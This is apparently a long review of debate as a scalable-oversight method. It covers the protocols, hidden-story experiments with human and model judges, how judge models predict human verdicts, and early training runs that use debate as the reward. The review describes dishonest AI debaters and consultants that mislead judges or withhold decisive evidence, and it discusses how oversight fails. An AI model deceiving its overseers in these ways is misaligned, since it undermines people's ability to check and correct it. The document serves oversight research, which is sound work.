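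B picks some subclaims more often than others. Suppose A says that the owner approved sending the customer list. Everyone agrees that A has shown this if the approving email came from the owner and at least two of three signs indicate that it referred to the list. A claims that the email came from the owner and that all three signs are present. B should challenge the claim about the email 40% of the time and the claim about each sign 20% of the time. If A's conclusion is false, either the claim about the email is false or at least two of the claims about the signs are. In both cases B has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim, so the ρ of this argument is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

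A standard calculation called a linear program finds these weights for any agreed rule. B needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need any idea of which part is false. One run of a debate with d levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If A supports each claim with nine pieces of evidence as before, four levels of splitting produce 6,561 claims at the bottom. One run catches a false answer at least 9.5% of the time, so 30 runs would catch it about 95% of the time. If every claim had to be true, reaching 95% could take nearly 20,000 runs, and checking all 6,561 claims would be quicker.

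The two protocols compare as follows:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | A, where B's probability seems most wrong | B, at random with calculated weights |
| What B has to produce | Probabilities whose errors A cannot predict | The weights, from the structure of the argument |
| What the guarantee covers | Questions on average | Every individual question |
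| When honesty is the best strategy | At an equilibrium where A commits first and B responds | Whatever the other debater does |

An average-case guarantee allows A to be wrong on a small share of questions. That may be acceptable when training a model on thousands of logs, but the owner has only one set. The worst-case guarantee from Li and colleagues applies to that set if the debaters repeat the debate often enough and the person judges the small claims correctly.

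The difference in the last row of the table affects how hard the debaters are to train. In prover-estimator debate, B has a good reply to any dishonest A, but that reply may depend on A's strategy in complicated ways. Developers would have to update B several times for every update to A, so that A always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, so neither debater can do better by lying, whatever its opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Both protocols still need an agreed rule for combining subclaims.

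### Attempts to test the protocols

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Training made little difference. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%, even though it could see the passage.

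Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models learn from it, and they argue that scale was not the only cause. This is hard to judge from their experiments. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and 120 rounds of training took four days. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' answers, instead of through the zero-sum rewards in the proof. The debates were shallow, and none of the tests contained deliberately hidden flaws. The experiments show that small models had trouble playing the game at all, but they are weak evidence about whether the game would stop obfuscated arguments.

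Li and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody seems to have tried either protocol with human debaters. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that the field needed datasets that test for them. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted success to mean that debate gets the right answer very reliably. Experiments that only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

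Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so there would be no mathematical error for the honest debater to point out. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and that judgement is hard to divide into steps.

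Guan and Hou recommend working up to such tests in stages. Developers would first train the estimator on claims whose answers a program can check, until its probabilities are reliable. They would then train both debaters together, and add deep arguments with hidden flaws only once that training is stable.

Researchers could plant a single incriminating line in some agent logs and a slight bias spread over hundreds of entries in others. They could keep all the logs the same length, short enough for people to read in full, and give the dishonest debaters plenty of practice. If the honest side won when there was a line to quote but lost when there was only the bias, the difficulty would come from the kind of evidence rather than the amount of text.

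## Experiments with human judges who could not read the text

Experimenters have run small versions of this test with short stories instead of logs. In a hidden-passage task, the debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the parts they quote. In some early versions, the judge could look at the story, but not for long enough to read it.

Barnes and Christiano explain in *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report, that they tried text questions of this kind before settling on physics. They preferred physics because its concepts would be unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Stories are a better model of the owner's problem, because the judge could understand the story and only lacks the chance to read it. Other people have read it, so experimenters can compare the judge's verdict with theirs.

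### An answer key made by readers

The main studies all take their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether models can understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science-fiction stories. The texts are 1,500 to 6,000 words long and average 5,159 tokens.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers to each. Five people then tried to answer each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit and answered the same questions.

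The answer key is the majority view of the people who had read the whole text, including the question's writer. It differs from the writer's own answer in about 4% of cases. Pang and colleagues dropped the roughly 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Half of the remaining questions count as hard because most of the people who skimmed the text got them wrong.

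A judge's accuracy on QuALITY therefore measures how often the judge agrees with the majority of informed humans, rather than with a particular person. When three new people read a text and voted, their answer matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard questions.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They reduced each question's answer choices to the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for their assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets of the story as evidence. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, enough for 1,472 questions.

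The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and answer. They had either the story alone, the story and both sides' snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Snippets raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy slightly, to between 68% and 72%.

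Workers who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no clear difference. Nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them, understandably, since half the arguments defended a wrong answer.

The two writers had worked independently, so neither could point out flaws in the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

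Judges who had only the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when judges also read the opening arguments and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. These differences were not statistically significant, but judges who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong. When the researchers changed the scoring to favour abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, this harm disappeared, but the arguments still did not help.

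Poor writing does not seem to be the explanation. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and scored those for the correct answers higher than those for the wrong ones.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not show judges the story. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, and readers had said that each needed more than a sentence or two of context. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer, and in 91% of debates they first put the probability that an answer was correct between 45% and 55%.

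Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. To discourage long debates, the judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer after continuing twice would score −0.42.

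Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project and the group of debaters changed during that time.

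The judges' probabilities were less impressive than their verdicts. A judge who said 50% throughout would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by staying at 50%. A few confident mistakes lower the average score sharply under this scoring rule, and judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right only 88% of the time. This overconfidence matters if a judge model will learn from people's probabilities instead of their choices.

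Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no benefit from having an opponent. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted. It was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look safe. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

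### Model debaters that argue well

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

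The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. They did not select on accuracy, because in real use nobody would have an answer key to select with. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, without the story, judged the same questions:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
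| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The figure for human judges without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, and human readers match the answer key on about 89% of hard questions, or somewhat more. People who read a 900-word debate therefore did nearly as well as people who read the story. The model judge did not come as close.

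The human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of six judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Developers who need a small number of very good labels could keep only the confident verdicts or combine those of six judges, although six judges cost six times as much as one.

Khan and colleagues then asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive, as they would with training. They built 20 debaters from four models, varying the number of drafts and whether the model revised its arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and each received an Elo rating. Elo ratings predict wins by the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The debater from the human experiment had a rating of 141 and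 a version of GPT-3.5 had −60, so the first should win about 76% of debates between them.

Debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, so the judge was more accurate when two copies of a persuasive debater argued than when two copies of a weak one did. As consultants became more persuasive, by contrast, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

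A smaller test with people supported the same conclusion, since human judges did worse with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but the choice of model affected persuasiveness most, and a stronger model also reads the story better and finds better quotations. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of making a model of fixed ability more persuasive. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also weak optimization compared with reinforcement learning.

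### Why the later results were positive

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who argued | Judge's access to the story | Judge's accuracy with debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Professional writers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with snippets only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Professional writers | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with snippets only |
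| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

Accuracy is not directly comparable between rows because the researchers selected their questions differently. Comparisons within each row are more informative, and their results probably depend most on whether the judge had access to the story. A judge with a search function and 90 seconds can learn a good deal without help, and Michael and colleagues suspected that judges in the earlier studies mostly skimmed the story and paid little attention to the arguments. Judges who cannot see the story have only the arguments to go on.

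The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had snippets chosen by two opposing writers, and found that they didn't. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that a model judge did best with quotations alone. Neither of the later studies gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so these studies show that people judge better with two opposed experts than with one, but not that the arguments themselves helped.

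Much of debate's benefit may come from giving each side a reason to find its best evidence. Who picks the evidence matters more than how much of it the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did worse with the consultants. Opposing debaters who only found quotations would still be useful to the owner of the logs, because the hard part is finding the line about the customer list.

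The number of turns is a weaker explanation. Michael and colleagues thought it helped that either side could always reply again and the judge could ask questions. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse with more rounds.

Verified quotations cannot explain the difference, because the earlier judges had them too. The writers highlighted their snippets in the story itself, and judges could click on a snippet to go to the place it came from. Debaters' skill explains a different contrast. Debate was no better than consultancy with GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but it was about ten points better with more persuasive debaters.

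### Evidence that never surfaced

Michael and colleagues went through every wrong verdict in the sessions with human debaters and consultants, about 25 of each kind, and noted what had caused it. Many errors had more than one cause:

| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest consultant never revealed the key evidence | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
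| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 0% | 21% |

Several of these problems have simple remedies. For example, a rule could require the judge to wait for at least one more round, or to hear a reply after changing sides. The largest problem in both columns, that the judge never saw the decisive passage, is harder to fix. In debate, unlike in consultancy, one debater had a reason to show the passage but overlooked it or did not see its importance.

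The same pattern appeared in the 161 wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined. Judges had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant in 74% of the consultancy errors. The honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of the debate errors, and in 26% the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with any quotations.

Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to overlook less. That is plausible, but their debaters worked with stories of about 5,000 words, which they could reread whenever they liked. The owner's logs are 600 times as long, and experiments on short stories can't show whether better debaters would make up for so much more text.

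### From a story to three million words

The people who checked QuALITY's questions took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer 20 questions about it. Agent logs can be much longer. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs developed *Transect* (2026), a software package for following long agent runs, and demonstrated it on a single evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, as much text as 2,500 QuALITY passages. The roughly 200 words that a judge typically saw in a debate between people would be less than 0.01% of the owner's logs.

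Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which human judges decided debates about a text too long for a person to read. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that the positive result came from only one domain. Later studies with human judges have tried other subjects, not longer texts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

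*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, and each person judged only one question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the standard debate condition and changed little in consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped in both of these studies, but judges' final accuracy was much lower than on the hidden stories.

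The closest studies of people checking the work of AI agents do not involve debate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the usual record of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

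Besides length, these experiments also differ from the owner's problem in leaving out cases where informed people disagree. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used only questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the same answer. Such disagreement is common with agent logs, as the students' annotations in *LongRCA Bench* showed. Even on the selected story questions, Michael and colleagues' debaters found the official answer completely arguable in 10% of cases and probably or definitely wrong in another 3%.

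Most of the questions also depend on only part of the story. Readers said they needed a third of the text or more for about a quarter of the hard questions. High accuracy on the rest is evidence that debate can find the right passage, which would help with the customer list. It is much weaker evidence that debate can handle judgements that build up over a whole text, such as whether the agent gradually became pushier with customers.

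None of the studies tested whether a debate leads people to the conclusion they would reach after reading everything. The pilot for the two-turn study came closest. Its judges answered from the snippets, some of them with arguments too, and then answered again after up to five minutes with the story. Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set time limits. A fuller version, in which judges read the whole story after the debate, would add only about 20 minutes of reading per story and would measure the informed judgement directly instead of through other readers' votes.

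Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, warn that hiding a text only approximates the gap between people and AI systems that reason better than they do. This matters less for the owner, who lacks time rather than ability. A more serious concern is that the dishonest debaters may not have argued as well as possible. Khan and colleagues used models already trained to be honest, which often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues used mostly students with a few months of practice at the task, and acknowledge that the students may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

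## Model judges in place of human judges

Training might need 100,000 verdicts. At four minutes each, they would take one person more than three working years, so a judge model has to give nearly all of them.

Most experiments with model judges measure how often the judge picks the correct side, because datasets come with correct answers and human verdicts on debates are scarce. But there is no answer key for what the owner of the mail-order business would object to. Judging debates about that takes a different skill, because the model has to pick the side the owner would pick.

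### Six pixels of a digit

The first debate experiment used a small neural network as the judge, and images instead of language. Irving and colleagues trained the network to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using six randomly chosen bright pixels from each image. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a second network that saw only four pixels.

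These networks then judged a game between two players who could see the whole image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The researchers tried the game with and without a rule that the liar had to name the false digit at the start:

| Pixels shown | Picked at random | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
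|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without the rule, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. If the image showed a 5, the liar could start with pixels that suited an 8, then switch to a 6 if the honest player's pixels ruled out the 8. Under the rule, a liar who claimed an 8 had to stay with it, so the honest player only needed pixels that distinguished a 5 from an 8. Similarly, a debater who has said that the owner approved the copying of the customer list cannot later claim that nobody copied it.

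Committing to a digit also reduced the judge's choice from ten digits to two. This doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked.

The players chose each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations and looking up how the judge would respond, rather than by learning from experience, so the results are close to the best possible play against a fixed judge. Even so, the liar won about one in nine of the games with six pixels. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 4 was a 9. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show the dark gap in the 4 where a 9 has a stroke. Debaters have the same difficulty with logs. They can quote an email in which the owner approves something, but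 if no such email exists, they can only challenge the opponent to produce one.

### A stronger judge without the evidence

A more capable judge might need less help from the debaters. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how far a judge's ability can make up for missing text. They asked three models to find errors in other models' answers, with and without the source material.

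In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer was that the passages retrieved by the system did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

On answers like this one, the most capable judge scored an F1 of 0.217 without the source document, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. On another set of 1,100 claims, where guessing would score 50%, all three judges scored between 56% and 59% without the source and between 77% and 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for leaving out the source.

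In two cases the source raised judges' scores only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.9% on dialogues and from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues think the judge could not use the source here. If so, giving a judge model all of the owner's logs might help little even if they fitted into its context window.

Short extracts worked much better. With only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, although it raised slightly more false alarms. This is encouraging for debate, which also gives the judge extracts. But a program that selects text by its similarity to the claim might miss important evidence. In the argument over the customer list, the most important message was about product photos and did not mention customers. An opponent who has read the logs has a reason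 to find that message.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions sampled from each of nine sets. For three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters in the main experiments were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

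When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with a debate than without one. But all the judges were most accurate when they could read the text. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were nearly as accurate as readers of the text, so model judges seem to lose more accuracy when they have to rely on a debate.

When the judge could see the whole problem, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 became slightly more accurate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly change. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse on the text problems, but the debaters there were copies of it and had no information that it lacked.

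Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also analysed separately the sessions in which a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden texts, that answer was right 88% of the time. A judge who always believed such a consultant would also be right 88% of the time, but would never catch a mistake. The actual judges tended to believe the consultant, and were much less accurate when it was wrong. When the model had an opponent, judges caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy on the hidden texts was lower than with a consultant alone.

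For training, it may be worth using a less accurate judge if it catches more mistakes, because a judge that approves every answer provides no signal for improving the model's answers.

The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions, and suggest fine-tuning judges for the task. A judge model for the owner's logs would be fine-tuned this way, so it might do better than these results suggest.

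### When a critic is worth listening to

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked more closely at problems the judge can see. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers compared its verdict with an automatic test. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

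The researchers scored the judges by averaging their F1 on correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge could not do well by always approving. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
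|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards its mistakes.

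In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges in these pairings also checked less once a critic was present, and summarised its objections as if they were testimony. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, five pairings are too few to tell how much the benefit of debate depends on the critic's advantage and how much on the judge's checking.

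Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, also judged the debates in the top row. The gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better with consultancy but no better with debate, so it needed the critic less.

A critic that reads the owner's logs well starts with an advantage over a judge that has not read them. It is less certain that the judge will check the critic's claims. In a hidden-text debate, the judge cannot work through the problem alone and can only check whether the verified quotations support the claim. A judge that skips this check will accept false accusations.

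Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message accounted for all of the improvement, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. A single critique would therefore be a more efficient way to label solutions that the judge can see, but it would be risky for the logs. In the argument over the customer list, the judge needed B's second message to learn that the owner's email was about photos. If the judge had seen only B's opening accusation, an innocent agent would have had no chance to answer it.

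### People and models as judges of the same questions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human judges with eight model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each question had one true and one false statement, and each debater defended one of them in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example, that supersonic airliners had never existed.

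The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for people and for the models whose figures the researchers report individually. These models had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
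| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, so the results are more mixed than the title suggests. The human result is also less impressive than it looks, because people started below 50% and a debate that only made their answers more random would have raised their accuracy. With about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

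Most of the models had probably already learned the facts in training, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why debate helped Khan and colleagues' model judge so much, since that judge had no other source of information about the stories. A model judge would also lack information about the owner's logs, because they are private.

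The researchers also instructed some of the models to hold the mistaken beliefs, so that they would have something to correct. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps choosing the false statement may just be following its instructions.

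Panels of judges also worked differently for people and models. The combined votes of several people, weighted by confidence, rose in accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of models did not reliably improve when they grew from three members to seven. Voting cancels out errors that differ between judges, and copies of the same model tend to make the same errors. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not it was right. But in panels of seven that mixed several models and personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

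### Why an accurate judge can predict people badly

GPT-5.2 was right after 90.4% of debates and people were right after 57.6%. If both had judged the same debates, there would have been at least 33 in every hundred where GPT-5.2 was right and the person was wrong. It could therefore have matched at most 67% of the human verdicts. In general, when there are two possible answers,

highest possible agreement = 1 − |a − h|

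where a is the accuracy of the judge model and h is the accuracy of the people. A judge that always knew the truth would agree with people exactly as often as they were right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* directly measures agreement between human and model judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge 448 debates about COVID-19, then had GPT-4o judge the same claims from the same debates. They also tried giving GPT-4o a persona based on a participant, with details such as age, education, politics and views on vaccines and masks.

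GPT-4o was more accurate with personas than the people were. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it, and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. The researchers see this as a sign that models with personas could help supervise other AI systems.

The same judges were much worse at predicting people's verdicts. After a debate, GPT-4o reached the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were independent, so GPT-4o and the people agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. But GPT-4o still disagreed with them about a third of the time, despite being almost exactly as accurate, because it made different mistakes.

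Personas helped more with consultancy, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Rahman and colleagues infer that consultancy verdicts depend more on who is judging than debate verdicts do. It is unclear how much higher agreement after a debate could go, since two people judging the same debate would not always agree either.

Whether such disagreement is a problem depends on the question. In a debate about who owns the backup server, a judge model that is right when the owner is wrong gives a better training signal. But when the question is whether the owner would mind, the correct answer is whatever the owner thinks, so a judge model with different standards is wrong. Scores on science questions or COVID-19 claims cannot measure this second kind of error.

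A judge model should match the owner's quick verdicts except where reading the full log would have changed the owner's mind. Developers could teach it these exceptions only with logs short enough for the owner to read in full after judging the debate.

Evidence from a related task is more encouraging. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), models rated debate speeches that people had also rated. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and larger models generally agreed with people more. Strong models tended to give lower scores than people. This might not matter much when a judge chooses between two debaters, since a judge that marks both down equally still picks the same winner. But it is easier to rate a speech without knowing the facts than to decide who is right about a hidden text.

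Checking one judge model against another is easy but may not show whether either is accurate. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading models that rated contributions to debates often agreed strongly with one another, partly because models from the same family learn from similar data. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement did not reliably match the official scores. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the judge model with people on the same debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

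Carro et al. and Rahman et al. used existing models as judges, giving them a prompt and, in some cases, a description of a person, but did not train them on human verdicts. A judge model trained on a few thousand of the owner's verdicts would probably predict the owner better than GPT-4o predicted strangers.

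## Training runs that used debate as the reward

Nearly all the experiments described so far left the debaters unchanged and tested whether a debate helped the judge. The owner of the mail-order business also needs to train a model on verdicts from debates until its first answer about the logs matches what the owner would conclude. Julian Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that by 2024 debate had made supervisors more accurate, but research had not yet reached the goal of making the trained models more accurate.

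A more accurate judge does not always provide a better training reward. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right. A judge that approves every answer is right 60% of the time, but the model learns nothing from it because every answer earns the same reward. A judge that approves 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones is right only 54% of the time. Yet right answers earn three times as much reward from it on average, so training favours them. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, makes this point in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). A judge can also do well on current debates but badly once the model has learned arguments that fool it.

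### Two early runs on hidden stories

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes one of the earliest runs. Two copies of Claude 2 debated questions about QuALITY stories, each defending one of two answers in a single statement written without seeing the other's. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan left replies out.

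The reward was the judge's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the judge gave the debater's answer. If the judge gave an answer a probability of 80%, the debater arguing for it earned +1.39 and the opponent earned −1.39.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the correct answers to the training questions. After 50 steps, its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw the questions but no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from better guessing. But these figures average over debaters of different strengths, so they mostly measure what the judge learned from the answer key. The judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. This result is of limited use to the owner, who has no answer key.

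*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a judge closer to the one the scheme needs. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on the human verdicts that Michael et al. and Khan et al. had collected, with its weights then kept fixed. Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo judged a lone consultant correct 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

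The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, and each spoke twice. The researchers trained them with a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. At each turn, a program sampled two speeches for the same side. For each speech, it played out the rest of the debate and recorded r, the judge's average confidence in that side. It then used the Bradley–Terry formula, with 7r as each speech's score, to set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other.

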